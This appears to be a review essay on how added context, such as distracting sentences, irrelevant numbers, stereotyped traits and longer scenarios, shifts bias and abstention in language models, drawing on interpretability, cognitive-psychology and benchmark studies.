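In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use the term "contextual entrainment" for a model's tendency to favour words that are already in its prompt. They gave models a factual question, such as which continent Greece is in, after a short text, which was a related fact (Japan is in Asia), a fact about something else, a false statement or a single random word. In every case, the models gave a higher probability to the word that the text had introduced. That word usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the text could multiply it by 10 to 100.

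The effect occurs with random words, so meaning cannot be the whole cause. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, however, so meaning still influences its size. The effect is not always harmful. Llama-3.1-8B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with "love" or "football", but it answered "Spanish" when a sentence about Russian in Russia came first.

Niu and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. They attached an on/off switch to every head in Llama-3.1-8B and trained the switches to find a small set whose removal restored the correct answer's lead. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 of the 1,024 heads, which they then tested on questions not used in the search. With all heads on, a distracting sentence raised the wrong word's average rank among possible next tokens from about 1,757 to 38. With the 36 heads off, the sentence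 raised it only to 1,290. The model still did nearly as well on translation and spelling tasks, so switching off the heads had not simply broken the model.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended this work to whole sentences and added a control that switched off random heads. In six models, a sentence's presence in the prompt made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as likely on average. Switching off a shared set of 2% to 4% of heads reduced that to about three times, while switching off equally many random heads had almost no effect. Switching off the shared set also raised accuracy on questions with a distracting sentence by 3.8 points on average. These heads therefore contribute to the distraction, which inspecting weights could not have shown.

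The two teams disagree about how general the heads are. Niu and colleagues found largely different sets of heads for different kinds of fact, with some overlap, while Liu and Chu found a common core. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) points out that if the sets are separate, anyone who wants to reduce entrainment may have to search for heads again for each kind of question.

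Liu and Chu also used opinion questions from the World Values Survey, which are closer to judging a job candidate than factual questions are. Before each question, they put an opinion on a different subject, such as a wish for neighbours with the same customs before a question about the importance of family. When a model's original answer was supportive, it stayed supportive 82% of the time after an unrelated supportive opinion and 73% of the time after an unrelated opposing one. When the original answer was opposing, it stayed opposing 64% of the time after an opposing opinion and 55% after a supportive one. In both cases, the model kept its original side about 9 percentage points more often when the irrelevant opinion was on that side. Many answers changed even then, which entrainment toward the added opinion cannot explain.

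In the interview example, entrainment should make both "something wrong" and "poor fit" somewhat more likely, because both phrases appear in the question. Repeating "poor fit" anywhere else in the prompt should make the biased answer more likely still, even in a remark that the candidate's jacket was a poor fit. Mentioning a sigh should have little effect through entrainment, because it repeats no words from either option. The stronger form of the attention view requires the sigh to matter because of its meaning.

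Larger models may be moving in that direction. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. With scale, the boost that a false statement gave to the wrong answer's raw score fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Liu and Chu tested newer models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones were generally less inclined to repeat an opinion from the prompt word for word, but more inclined towards other sentences that resembled it. Current frontier models are far larger than any of these, and nobody has published comparable measurements for them.

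### An irrelevant number

Anchoring offers a cleaner test because the cue is a number, which an experimenter can remove without shortening the prompt. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 factual questions with nine numerical options. In the control version, they replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length. Any difference in results between the versions is therefore due to the number, not the length of the prompt.

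All four models' estimates moved towards the number. The shift was largest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average estimate moved by 14% of the range of options towards a low number and by 20% towards a high one. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was only about 4% in either direction.

To find which parts of the model carry the effect, the researchers ran it on the control prompt, kept the activations in some parts and replaced all the others with the corresponding activations from the prompt with the number. If the answer stays close to the control answer, the parts they kept account for most of the effect. This disrupts the model less than switching heads off, since every activation comes from running the model on a real prompt.

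When Owusu and colleagues ranked whole components, such as heads, small sets recovered the effect only moderately well. The better of their component-ranking methods scored between 0.60 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that even a tiny set recovers the whole effect. Ranking the connections between components scored between 0.92 and 0.97. The number seems to influence the model through particular routes, and many components along those routes presumably have other functions too. This supports the general idea that a cue's influence can be traced, but it counts against the simpler picture in which a few heads attend strongly to the cue.

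The routes also differ between models, so there is no single place to look for attention to a cue. They run mostly through the middle and later layers in the Qwen models and through earlier layers in the Llama models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, which used a similar replacement method, reported in 2025 that the effect appears in early layers.

### The search for heads that carry social bias

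If some attention heads specialise in stereotypes, added detail might do harm by making them more active. Han, Song and colleagues claimed to have found such heads in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025). They asked models questions like whether men or women are more trustworthy, and either demanded an immediate answer or asked for step-by-step thinking. Immediate answers were unfair much more often. They scored each head by how strongly its output pointed in the same direction as the response, and switched off heads that scored high for unfair responses but not for fair ones. For single questions with immediate answers, the share of unfair answers fell from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Switching off random heads made Llama's answers unfair more often and Qwen's only slightly less often.

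In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) repeated the procedure on the same two models and again found a gap between immediate and step-by-step answers, but this time switching off the selected heads did not reduce unfairness. The original description left some choices open, so Alam tried two readings of it on each model, which produced four sets of heads. Switching off three of these sets left unfairness about the same or made it worse. Switching off the fourth seemed to reduce it by 12.7 points, but 31% of the responses became impossible to classify. The intervention had damaged the model, so it made fewer clear choices between men and women.

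To check whether the replication failed only because the test was too weak, Alam switched off heads that scored high for fair responses, which in these tests are mostly refusals to choose. This reliably turned refusals into unfair answers, so the test could detect an effect of this kind. Switching off random sets of heads in Qwen produced unfairness rates from 64% to 100%, compared with 76% when no heads were off, so the usual comparison with a single random set means little. However, Alam selected the heads using 60 questions, compared with 2,516 for Han and colleagues, and ran compressed versions of the models. The original result is now doubtful, but one audit of this size does not refute it.

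The audit also shows how observation can mislead. A direct test refuted the theory that Qwen's "bias heads" were really responding to response length, which observation had supported. The pattern of head scores had a correlation of −0.95 with a pattern based only on length, and several further checks supported the same explanation. But when Alam asked directly for short and long answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the score among the short answers.

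The choice among four prompt wordings explained 64% of the variation. This makes it hard to compare head activity in a bare and a detailed prompt, because the scores would probably differ a great deal whether or not the detail had made the model more biased.

Other searches have had mixed results. In *BiasGym* (2025), removing the top-ranked heads weakened stereotypes at first, but removing more of them brought no further gain. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that switching off the most stereotype-related neurons (units smaller than a head) in two small models reduced bias only minimally. Adiga and colleagues placed bias mainly in the later layers, but *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) found that the heads whose removal reduced gender bias in Llama-7B were spread over all layers.

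### Detail that is only about the situation

The best of these experiments show that a cue in the text can shift an answer towards it, and that changing the model's internal calculation can weaken this effect. The evidence is good for distracting facts and irrelevant numbers, and weaker for stereotypes. But in all of them, the researchers added or removed the cue itself, or changed how much the model drew on it or on the possible answers. Nobody seems to have kept an irritable remark in both versions of a prompt, added a time and a place to only one, and measured whether the remark then influenced the answer more.

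The closest comparison is the condition in which Niu and colleagues put an unrelated true fact before the question. In most of their models, this slightly lowered the score of the correct answer, so irrelevant text can do some harm. But the fact raised the probability of its own words, and a higher probability of "Friday" or "loading bay" does not help a model choose between asking a question and rejecting a candidate.

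When added detail only sets the scene, entrainment predicts almost no change in bias, and the arithmetic of attention predicts a small improvement. The view that detail draws attention to the biasing cue is plausible when the detail dwells on the candidate's mood. If the unpublished sentences in Knipper and colleagues' Level 2 prompts are mostly about rooms and times of day, the attention view would have predicted a rise in the overattribution score instead of the fall they found.

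## The view that models give stereotyped detail too much weight

On this view, a fuller description does harm when the model treats the extra details as stronger evidence than they are. This could happen even if the model draws on every part of the prompt in sensible proportion. In the interview example, it might take full account of the excellent references but treat the short answers, the sigh and the glances at the clock as three separate reasons to think the candidate bad-tempered, when all three could come from one bad afternoon.

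The idea comes from research on people, who make the same kind of mistake.

### Descriptions and base rates

Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment, first published in 1973, in which people read short personality sketches of individuals from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. For any given sketch, the odds that it describes an engineer should be (7/3) / (3/7), or 5.44, times as high in the first case as in the second. The two sets of participants gave essentially the same probabilities.

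The closest parallel to harmful context is the sketch of Dick, which was deliberately uninformative but still made people's judgement worse. Without any sketch, people used the base rates correctly. After reading about Dick, they put the chance that he was an engineer at about 50%, whichever group he came from.

Later experiments found a milder effect, with people using base rates but giving them too little weight. *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) combined the original results with a series of replications. On average, people who read an uninformative sketch gave a probability of 63% when the base rate was 70%, and 43% when it was 30%.

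### How overlapping details add up

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds:

odds after a detail = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the detail is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how common it is if the hypothesis is false. Steve, the shy and tidy man, must be either a librarian or a farmer. If there are 20 farmers for every librarian, and being shy and tidy is four times as common among librarians as among farmers, the odds that Steve is a librarian rise from 1:20 to 4:20, a probability of about 17%.

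Now add that Steve has a passion for detail. Suppose that this trait, taken alone, is also four times as common among librarians. Tidy people tend to like detail whatever their job, however, so the new trait reveals little about someone already known to be tidy. The correct ratio compares only shy, tidy librarians with shy, tidy farmers:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among people who have A

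If the second ratio is 1.2, the odds become 4.8 to 20, or 19%. Someone who treats the two traits as independent multiplies by 4 again and gets 16 to 20, or 44%. This mistake is called double counting. The table adds a third trait of the same kind and a judge who counts the traits correctly but ignores the base rate.

| Traits in the description | Correct | Double counting | Ignoring the base rate |
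|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 17% | 80% |
| Two | 19% | 44% | 83% |
| Three | 22% | 76% | 85% |

Ignoring the base rate causes nearly all of its error with the first trait, while double counting causes none until a second trait is added, and more with each further trait. The bare prompt already contains the cue, so ignoring the base rate should distort the answers to both versions by similar amounts. Double counting is therefore a better candidate for explaining why the fuller version is more biased, but none of the experiments on language models described below tests for it directly.

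### Useless detail can also weaken a stereotype

Other research on people seems to show the opposite. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported a "dilution effect", in which information with no predictive value weakened the predictions people made about someone from that person's group. For example, people might be less confident that an engineer enjoys puzzles after learning that he has two brothers. If models behave like this, adding neutral facts to a prompt should make their answers less stereotyped.

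*Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, by Peters and Rothbart, offers a way to reconcile the findings. Its two experiments suggest that useless details matter because they change how well a person seems to fit the category. The details in the 1981 study happened to make the fit worse. A useless detail that seems typical of engineers can instead strengthen the prediction.

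If this view is right, mentioning the office behind the loading bay in the interview example should leave the impression of a bad-tempered person unchanged or slightly weaken it, while mentioning the sigh should strengthen it. The attention view leads to the same prediction for a different reason, so finding this pattern would not show which view is right.

It is also unclear whether people who respond to useless details are weighing evidence badly. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes the effect partly to the conversational rule that speakers mention things because they are relevant. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, people judged likelihood ratios for simple visual stimuli, and the paper questions whether they combine evidence wrongly at all. A manager who mentions a sigh probably thought it meant something, and a model trained on human conversation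 could reasonably treat the mention itself as weak evidence.

### Two modes of judgement in the same model

Li and Rui ran the most direct test of whether language models neglect base rates. They began with 16 problems, most of which supplied every number needed. In one, 15% of a city's population is at least 185 cm tall, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies an attacker as that tall. The probability that the attacker is that tall is 41%. The best models of mid-2024 got this right 96% of the time, compared with less than 35% for people.

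The next test supplied the base rate but left the models to judge the description. The researchers adapted the engineer and lawyer problem to a group of 100 professors, either 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities or the reverse, and described one of them, called Jason. The odds that he is a computer scientist should be nine times as high in the first group, whatever the description. These are GPT-4o's answers, with the range of odds ratios across all six models tested:

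| Description of Jason | 75% computer scientists | 25% computer scientists | GPT-4o's odds ratio | Range for six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, motivated, well liked | 75% | 25% | 9.0 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles | 78% | 74% | 1.3 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Imaginative, emotional, not very technical | 24% | 24% | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.6 |

With the bland description, which is nearly the same as Dick's, four of the six models followed the base rate almost perfectly, which is better than people do. But when the description fitted a stereotype, the models nearly stopped using the base rate. On a logarithmic scale, they made on average about 20% of the adjustment that Bayes' rule requires for the computer scientist and 8% for the humanities professor, while people made about 40% for stereotyped descriptions.

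Giving the stereotype too much weight is only half of this error. If GPT-4o was right to answer 74% when computer scientists were in the minority, it should have answered 96% for the same description when they were in the majority. It answered only 78%. The models seem to have based their answers on how well Jason fitted the type, with little adjustment for how many people of that type there were. This overestimates the stereotyped answer when it is rare and underestimates it when it is common.

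GPT-4o did better when Li and Rui changed "indicate your probability" to "compute your probability". Its odds ratios rose to 10.0 for the computer science description and 8.5 for the humanities one. A similar change might explain why resistance to representativeness recovered at Level 3 in the 45-model study, where prompts began to ask for careful reasoning. Overattribution did not recover, perhaps because there is no way to calculate how much of a bad mood comes from character.

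A single word was not enough in the last test, which supplied no numbers. It described Adam, a graduate student who loves animals, is curious about plants and enjoys puzzles. The models had to estimate the probability that he studied agricultural and veterinary science, business administration or computer science. When GPT-4o considered all three fields, it estimated that 4% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science, but gave Adam a 62% chance of being one of them. For both figures to be right, his description would have to be about 39 times as common among those students as among other graduate students.

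GPT-4o estimated that the description fit 75% of one group and 74% of the other, which would leave Adam's chance at about 4%. Those estimates are hard to believe, since a love of animals must be more common among future vets, but the three answers still cannot all be right. Across five models, the estimates for Adam closely followed ratings of how similar he was to a typical student in each field, with correlations of 0.87 or more.

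Li and Rui tried four increasingly explicit prompts telling GPT-4o to apply Bayes' rule. The first three left its estimate for Adam between 59% and 68%, and the last lowered it to 39%. Part of the problem was that GPT-4o recalled the base rate inconsistently. It gave 2% to 4% when asked separately, but used figures between 10% and 30% while working on Adam's case.

These models are all from 2024. Newer ones usually work through a problem before answering, and may do the calculation unprompted when they have the base rate. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons this way, had the highest representativeness score in the 45-model study, at 0.719, but Knipper and colleagues still classed 28% of its answers as biased.

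Li and Rui suggest that the habit of judging by resemblance comes from training on human preferences. In that training, a reward model, which learns to score answers, sees pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to rate the one that people preferred more highly. Its loss function, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer),

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Each comparison has one answer of each kind, so Li and Rui argue that the method ignores base rates and teaches models to fix on distinguishing features. They attribute the ability to apply Bayes' rule to training on worked mathematics problems.

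The first part of this conjecture is weak. Preference training compares good answers with bad ones, rather than engineers with lawyers, and it would reward answers that respected base rates if people preferred them. Testing models before and after preference training would help test the conjecture, but every model in the study had already been instruction-tuned.

### Exaggerated parties

A stereotype can exaggerate a real difference. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, define how representative an attribute is of a group as

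representativeness = share of the group with the attribute / share of a comparison group with it

This is a likelihood ratio, and it can be high for an attribute that most of the group lacks. In their example, about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Red hair is therefore at least five times as common among people of Irish descent, but guessing that any one of them has it would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

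To see whether models exaggerate in this way, the researchers used ten questions from a survey of American voters, on topics such as health insurance and defence spending. Republicans and Democrats had placed themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7. Six models, and human respondents, had to place the two parties on the same scale. The researchers estimated a factor γ (gamma) in this equation, which is a rearranged form of theirs:

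predicted Republican position = actual average + γ × (Republican average − Democratic average)

If γ is zero, the prediction is accurate, and if it is positive, the prediction places Republicans further from Democrats than they really are. The average γ was 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Suppose Republicans average 4.5 and Democrats 3.5. People would then place Republicans at about 4.9, GPT-4 at 5.4 and Gemini at 6.2. All six models had a higher average than people, though the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.16 for people and 0.71 to 2.19 for models.

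Some of what looks like exaggeration may be accurate, because the models answered a different question from the voters. Voters placed themselves, while the models placed "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party", and a party's official position can be more extreme than its average supporter's. The comparison with human predictions is fairer, because people had to place the parties too.

There is less evidence that representativeness causes the exaggeration. The researchers estimated how much each prediction varied with the likelihood ratios of the two most representative answers. For Democrats, the average effect was in the expected direction in all six models. For Republicans, it was in the opposite direction in Llama 2 and close to zero in GPT-4, and the standard deviations were often larger than the averages.

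Jeoung and colleagues also tried to reduce the exaggeration with instructions. They measured it with an index that divides the likelihood ratio of a model's most representative answer by that answer's real frequency in the group. Asking GPT-4 for reasons lowered its index on the voter survey from 115 to 33, but this barely changed Qwen2.5-72B's index, which was already low at 11. Warning Llama 3 8B about the bias raised its index from 11 to 17. Explicit reasoning may therefore reduce stereotyping in some models, as it did in the Jason test, but warning a model about the bias can increase it.

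### Individuals and groups

If fuller descriptions of people make models stereotype more, giving a model a persona should have a visible effect. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) tested this in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, using four Rorschach inkblots and eight abstract artworks, chosen because they have no established meaning. Participants wrote three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each image brought to mind. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did the same after being given a one-line persona such as "You are a Republican".

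In a separate task, people and models predicted what a whole group, such as Republicans or Democrats, would see. The researchers then gave each set of words to a language model, which guessed which of two groups it came from. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the range of accuracy across five pairs of groups and two classifying models.

| Source of the words | Own response or persona | Prediction about a group |
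|---|---|---|
| People | 46% to 60% | 57% to 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% to 83% | 71% to 99.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 56% to 84% | 72% to 97% |

The personas that were easiest to tell apart were introverts and extroverts. Without that pair, GPT-4o mini's personas could be told apart at most 65% of the time and Llama's at most 73%. Both models made groups far more distinct when asked about the group than when speaking as one of its members. People's own responses hardly differed by group, so most of the difference the models predicted wasn't real.

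The group question encouraged exaggeration by telling participants and models, falsely, that research had found significant differences between the two groups. People exaggerated less than models after reading the same statement, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. But the persona prompts did not include the statement, which makes the contrast between personas and group questions hard to interpret.

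Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini much richer information about individuals. They showed it a real participant's responses to three images and asked it to predict the response to a fourth. Its predictions for people from different groups were almost as similar as those for people from the same group. The predictions were less varied than real responses, but the extra information had not produced a stereotyped split between groups. This counts against the idea that any detail about a person leads a model to stereotype. However, the researchers deliberately left out demographic information, so the experiment didn't test prompts that combine a person's group with details that seem to fit it.

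The study also doesn't vary the number of traits in a persona, and neither do the tests of Jason, Adam and the political parties, so none of them can show whether a fifth stereotyped trait affects a model more than it should.

### Credit and blame

For overattribution, the relevant evidence is about how models explain success and failure. *Talent or Luck?* gave three models 140,000 prompts, built from 400 templates, about people who succeed or fail in settings such as school, work and sport. The models chose between effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. The researchers scored each answer from the probabilities that the model assigned to these causes:

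d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

A model that assigns 50% to effort, 20% to ability, 20% to difficulty and 10% to luck has a d of 0.4, so it leans towards explanations within the person. The smallest model, Aya-Expanse-8B, leaned towards difficulty and luck. Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort.

The researchers then added a second person who attempted the same task with the same result. When both people failed, all three models shifted towards blaming the person's effort or ability. This added context should have made the models blame the person less, because an exam is more likely to be hard if two people fail it. In Qwen, at least, the effect was not a general preference for internal causes, since the model gave people less credit for success when a second person also succeeded.

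This may be the closest there is to an independent demonstration that context increases overattribution, but it has weaknesses. The paired prompts asked for a separate explanation for each person, which could itself encourage the model to look for differences between them. The prompts also said too little about the circumstances to establish the right explanation in any one case. Even so, a shift towards blame is easier to criticise than a single answer, because the second person's failure is evidence that the task was difficult, whatever the true cause.

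In another version, an observer explained the outcome, and the researchers varied whether the prompt revealed the observer's race, religion or nationality. In the two larger models, revealing it generally moved the explanation further towards effort and ability. The observer's identity should be irrelevant, so this too looks like harm from non-diagnostic detail. But the paper is inconsistent about what the shifts mean, because it defines a negative shift as a move towards internal causes and elsewhere interprets negative shifts as a larger role for external circumstances.

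Other tests suggest that overattribution is modest when the prompt is simple. On the scale used by Malberg and colleagues, where 0 is no bias and 1 is the maximum, GPT-4o scored 0.18 for the fundamental attribution error and 0.06 for stereotyping, compared with 0.60 for anchoring. The prompts cast the model as a manager making a decision. Added detail could still increase these biases, but the test did not vary the amount of detail.

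### When the stereotyped answer is correct

Some answers that count as biased are good inferences. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) asked three chatbots which of five jobs Steve, who is described as shy, was likely to have. All three chose librarian. Talboy and Fuller consider this biased because, without further information, Steve is equally likely to have any of the five jobs. But the jobs can't be equally likely, because some are much more common than others and shyness is surely more common in some than in others. The original objection to "librarian" was only that it ignores the number of farmers.

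The photographer question, in which "It could be either" counts as the unbiased answer, has the same problem. Suppose that exactly one of the two men, casually dressed Benjamin or formally dressed James, is a photographer, and that 60% of photographers dress casually, compared with 40% of other men. There are two possibilities:

- Benjamin is the photographer. A photographer dresses casually with probability 0.6, and another man dresses formally with probability 0.6, which gives 0.36.
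- James is the photographer. A photographer dresses formally with probability 0.4, and another man dresses casually with probability 0.4, which gives 0.16.

Under these assumptions, the probability that Benjamin is the photographer is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, so he is the right answer to the question of who is *more likely* to be a photographer. Gemma 2 9B, which gave that answer, has the lowest representativeness score of all 45 models, at 0.275, but some of its "biased" answers may have been correct.

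Knipper and colleagues could reply that they were not testing accuracy. They classify answers as biased or unbiased regardless of whether they are correct, and their test rewards a model for admitting uncertainty. This reply has some merit, because nobody gave Gemma the 60% and 40% figures, and a 31% chance of being wrong about a person can be too high. If a wrong guess does three times as much harm as a right one does good, naming someone is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above 75%, so at 69% the model should decline to choose.

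This defence works well for a question like "Who's the therapist?", which calls for a definite answer, but poorly for "Who is more likely?", which a model can answer correctly even with low confidence.

The problem matters more when a prompt gets longer. Suppose the fuller version adds that Benjamin talks about lighting, which is three times as common among photographers as among other men, regardless of how they dress. The odds in Benjamin's favour rise from 2.25 to 6.75, and the probability from 69% to 87%. A careful model with the 75% threshold, which had declined to choose before, would now name Benjamin. The study's scoring would record an increase in bias, although the model had weighed the new evidence correctly.

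The fall in representativeness scores at Level 2 could therefore reflect double counting, the models updating correctly on diagnostic details, or both. The overemphasis on stereotypical cues that Knipper and colleagues suspect could come from the test writers rather than the models. A model might also start naming Benjamin without changing its estimate, if the longer prompt made it less likely to answer "It could be either".

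## The view that detail weakens trained caution

Developers train models to give cautious answers such as "It could be either," and added detail might weaken this habit. A model that stops giving that answer has become less cautious, whatever associations it has learned about photographers.

Added detail could weaken trained caution by making a question look answerable. The prompt still leaves out the answer, but it contains so much other information that naming someone seems reasonable. Alternatively, fairness training may have worked only on short prompts that resemble well-known tests, so a realistic prompt doesn't trigger the caution.

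These ideas apply to different cases. Asking the irritable candidate what is wrong is a form of abstention, and a long account of the interview could make further questions seem unnecessary. Overattribution would then rise even if the manager never mentioned the candidate's age, sex or ethnicity. Narrow fairness training would matter only if the manager mentioned such a trait, for example that the candidate was 60. If that explanation is right, age would then affect the answer more in the long version than in the bare one.

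### Feeling informed

People are also more willing to judge somebody they think they know. Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, showed students a film of a girl in either a rich or a poor neighbourhood and asked them to rate her academic ability. Students who saw only this film gave similar ratings for both neighbourhoods. Others also watched a second film, the same for everyone, in which she took a test and did well at some points and badly at others. These students rated her as more able if they thought she was rich than if they thought she was poor.

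In *Social Judgeability*, Yzerbyt, Schadron, Leyens and Rocher (1994) falsely told some participants that a listening task had given them facts about a person without their noticing. These participants' judgments of the person matched an occupational stereotype more closely than other participants' judgments did.

A language model could behave similarly without feeling anything. In reading exercises, the answer to a question that follows a detailed story is usually in the story. A model trained on many such exercises may therefore tend to name somebody when the story is long.

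### Longer versions of test questions

Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea in models, expanding ambiguous BBQ items in three steps. First, a language model reduced each item to a scene concrete enough to draw. The second step changed the groups in the scene, for instance from Asian and White European people to African and Middle Eastern people. Third, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote four detailed scenarios for each item. Three other models then judged whether each scenario answered the question, and the researchers kept only the scenarios (about 64%) for which all three judged the question unanswerable.

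They also reworded the questions, so the effect of the longer scenario can be separated from that of new wording. The table shows the share of decisive responses. The first two rows are averages over eight models, and the other rows are for single models on questions about gender, race, religion and nationality.

| | Original | New question only | Long scenario only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
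| Gender, race, religion, nationality | 23.8% | 26.6% | 48.7% | 54.0% |
| Age, disability, appearance, social class | 29.6% | 33.2% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Phi-4 | 7.2% | 9.8% | 55.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.5% | 6.2% | 13.8% | 18.2% |
| OLMo 2 | 71.2% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 87.5% |

The long scenario accounts for most of the increase, adding 25 to 26 points by itself, while the new question adds 3 or 4. The effect varies widely between models. Phi-4 went from almost always abstaining to usually naming somebody, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's rate stayed at 52% for the categories in the second row. Seven of the eight models are open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the eighth is a budget version of Gemini, so the results may not apply to the best current models.

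Phi-4's result is odd because one of the three judges, Phi-4-Reasoning, found every one of these scenarios unanswerable. Phi-4-Reasoning is a version of the same model with extra training in working through problems. The family can apparently recognise that the information is missing when asked about that directly, but Phi-4 still names somebody when asked who did it. That fits a lapse in trained caution better than a failure to understand the story.

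However, the experiment has serious problems. The new scenarios changed the groups being compared as well as the amount of detail, so part of the increase could come from the change in groups. The experiment also didn't test filler text of the same length.

Some of the scenarios may also have settled the question they were meant to leave open. Two people checked 600 samples against the judges' verdicts. One agreed with the judges on 89% of the items about gender, race, religion and nationality, and the other on 79%. For the remaining categories, they agreed on 84% and 71% respectively. If every disagreement was a scenario that settled the question, models always answered those, and nothing else changed, the decisive share in the first group of categories would rise from 23.8% to between 32% and 40%, compared with the observed 48.7%. In the second group, it would rise from 29.6% to between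 41% and 50%, compared with the observed 55.8%. Such scenarios could explain between a third and three quarters of the increase, but probably not all of it.

Finally, the study did not count how often the models named the person the stereotype would suggest, so it shows that they abstained less often but not whether they stereotyped more.

The results also give little support to the idea of narrow fairness training. Developers have worked more on gender and race than on age and disability, so the difference between the two groups of categories might reflect that training. If long scenarios stopped the training from having an effect, the difference should shrink, but it grew from 5.8 points with the original items to 7.1 points with the long scenarios. A defender could reply that models start with stronger stereotypes about age and disability, but that is an extra assumption.

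### Text without the answer

In retrieval, a program searches for documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. This too can make models abstain less often. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Sufficient Context*, their term for context that contains all the information needed for a definite answer. Without documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on all of their questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 84% and GPT-4o on 34%. With documents, the figures fell to 19%, 52% and 31%.

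Much of that fall was appropriate, because the documents often contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, models still tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may increase a model's confidence, which is similar to the effect in people. They also found that models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient context, partly by using what they already knew. Answering is more defensible there than in BBQ, where a model can't use general knowledge to work out which of two strangers was forgetful.

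Irrelevant text can instead make a model more cautious. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered about 84% of questions correctly without any documents. When given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, the model abstained in all 147 runs. For example, it would not name the team that the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for, though it had named the team correctly without the passages.

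Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues also told their models to use only the information provided, so that instruction cannot explain the difference. Their scenarios were about the people in the question, while the retrieved passages were about something else. If detail does make questions look answerable, it probably has to be on topic. A long description of the candidate might then make the interviewer's model less cautious, while a long history of the grocery chain should have no such effect.

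The text may also need to contain something that could pass for an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that prompting small models to abstain failed when a passage contained a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one. Answering is somewhat reasonable if the model treats such a passage as reliable. In the interview example, the sigh, unlike the Friday afternoon, could pass for an answer to whether the candidate is a poor fit.

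### Traits instead of group labels

If caution depends on familiar wording, a model should become less cautious when a prompt describes a group without naming it. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues tested this in *ImplicitBBQ* (2026). They replaced labels such as "old man" with "Person A" and "Person B", and added a sentence giving each a trait, such as wrinkles for Person A and smooth skin for Person B. To choose the traits, they collected 140 candidates from a database of common associations and asked roughly 200 students which group each one suggested. They kept the 64 that the students largely agreed on.

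They scored bias on ambiguous questions with this formula:

bias = (1 − share of abstentions) × (2 × stereotyped share of decisive answers − 1)

The score is 0 if a model always abstains or guesses evenly, and 1 if it always gives the stereotyped answer. These are the averages for eight open models with up to 120 billion parameters. The last row is calculated from the other two, not taken from the paper, and is approximate because those rows are rounded averages.

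| | Group label | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 88% | 27% |
| Bias score | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Stereotyped share of decisive answers | about 71% | about 72% |

The bias score rose sixfold because the models guessed about six times as often. Their guesses were no more stereotyped than before. We would expect this if the models' stereotypes stayed the same and only their caution failed. It is hard to explain if traits make a stereotype stronger.

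In a control condition that used the same structure with neutral sentences, such as one about Person A having a blue pen, the open models abstained on 93% to 100% of the ambiguous questions. Adding a sentence about each person was therefore not enough to stop them abstaining. This counts against the simplest form of the idea that detail makes a question look answerable, although one sentence per person adds much less detail than the scenarios in the BBQ expansion.

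The models may have treated the traits as clues. If a prompt mentions that one person has wrinkles and then asks who has trouble remembering things, a reader might name that person because there seems to be no other reason to mention the wrinkles. A detail like a blue pen doesn't suggest an answer in this way. If the models did treat the traits as clues, their mistake comes partly from how they interpret the prompt, and they may not have lost any of their fairness training.

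Another result supports the narrow-training explanation, though. When prompts included traits, adding five worked examples and an instruction to be fair raised the average abstention rate to 91%, while telling the models to think step by step raised it only to 56%. The models could evidently abstain in the new format once they had seen that the same rule applied.

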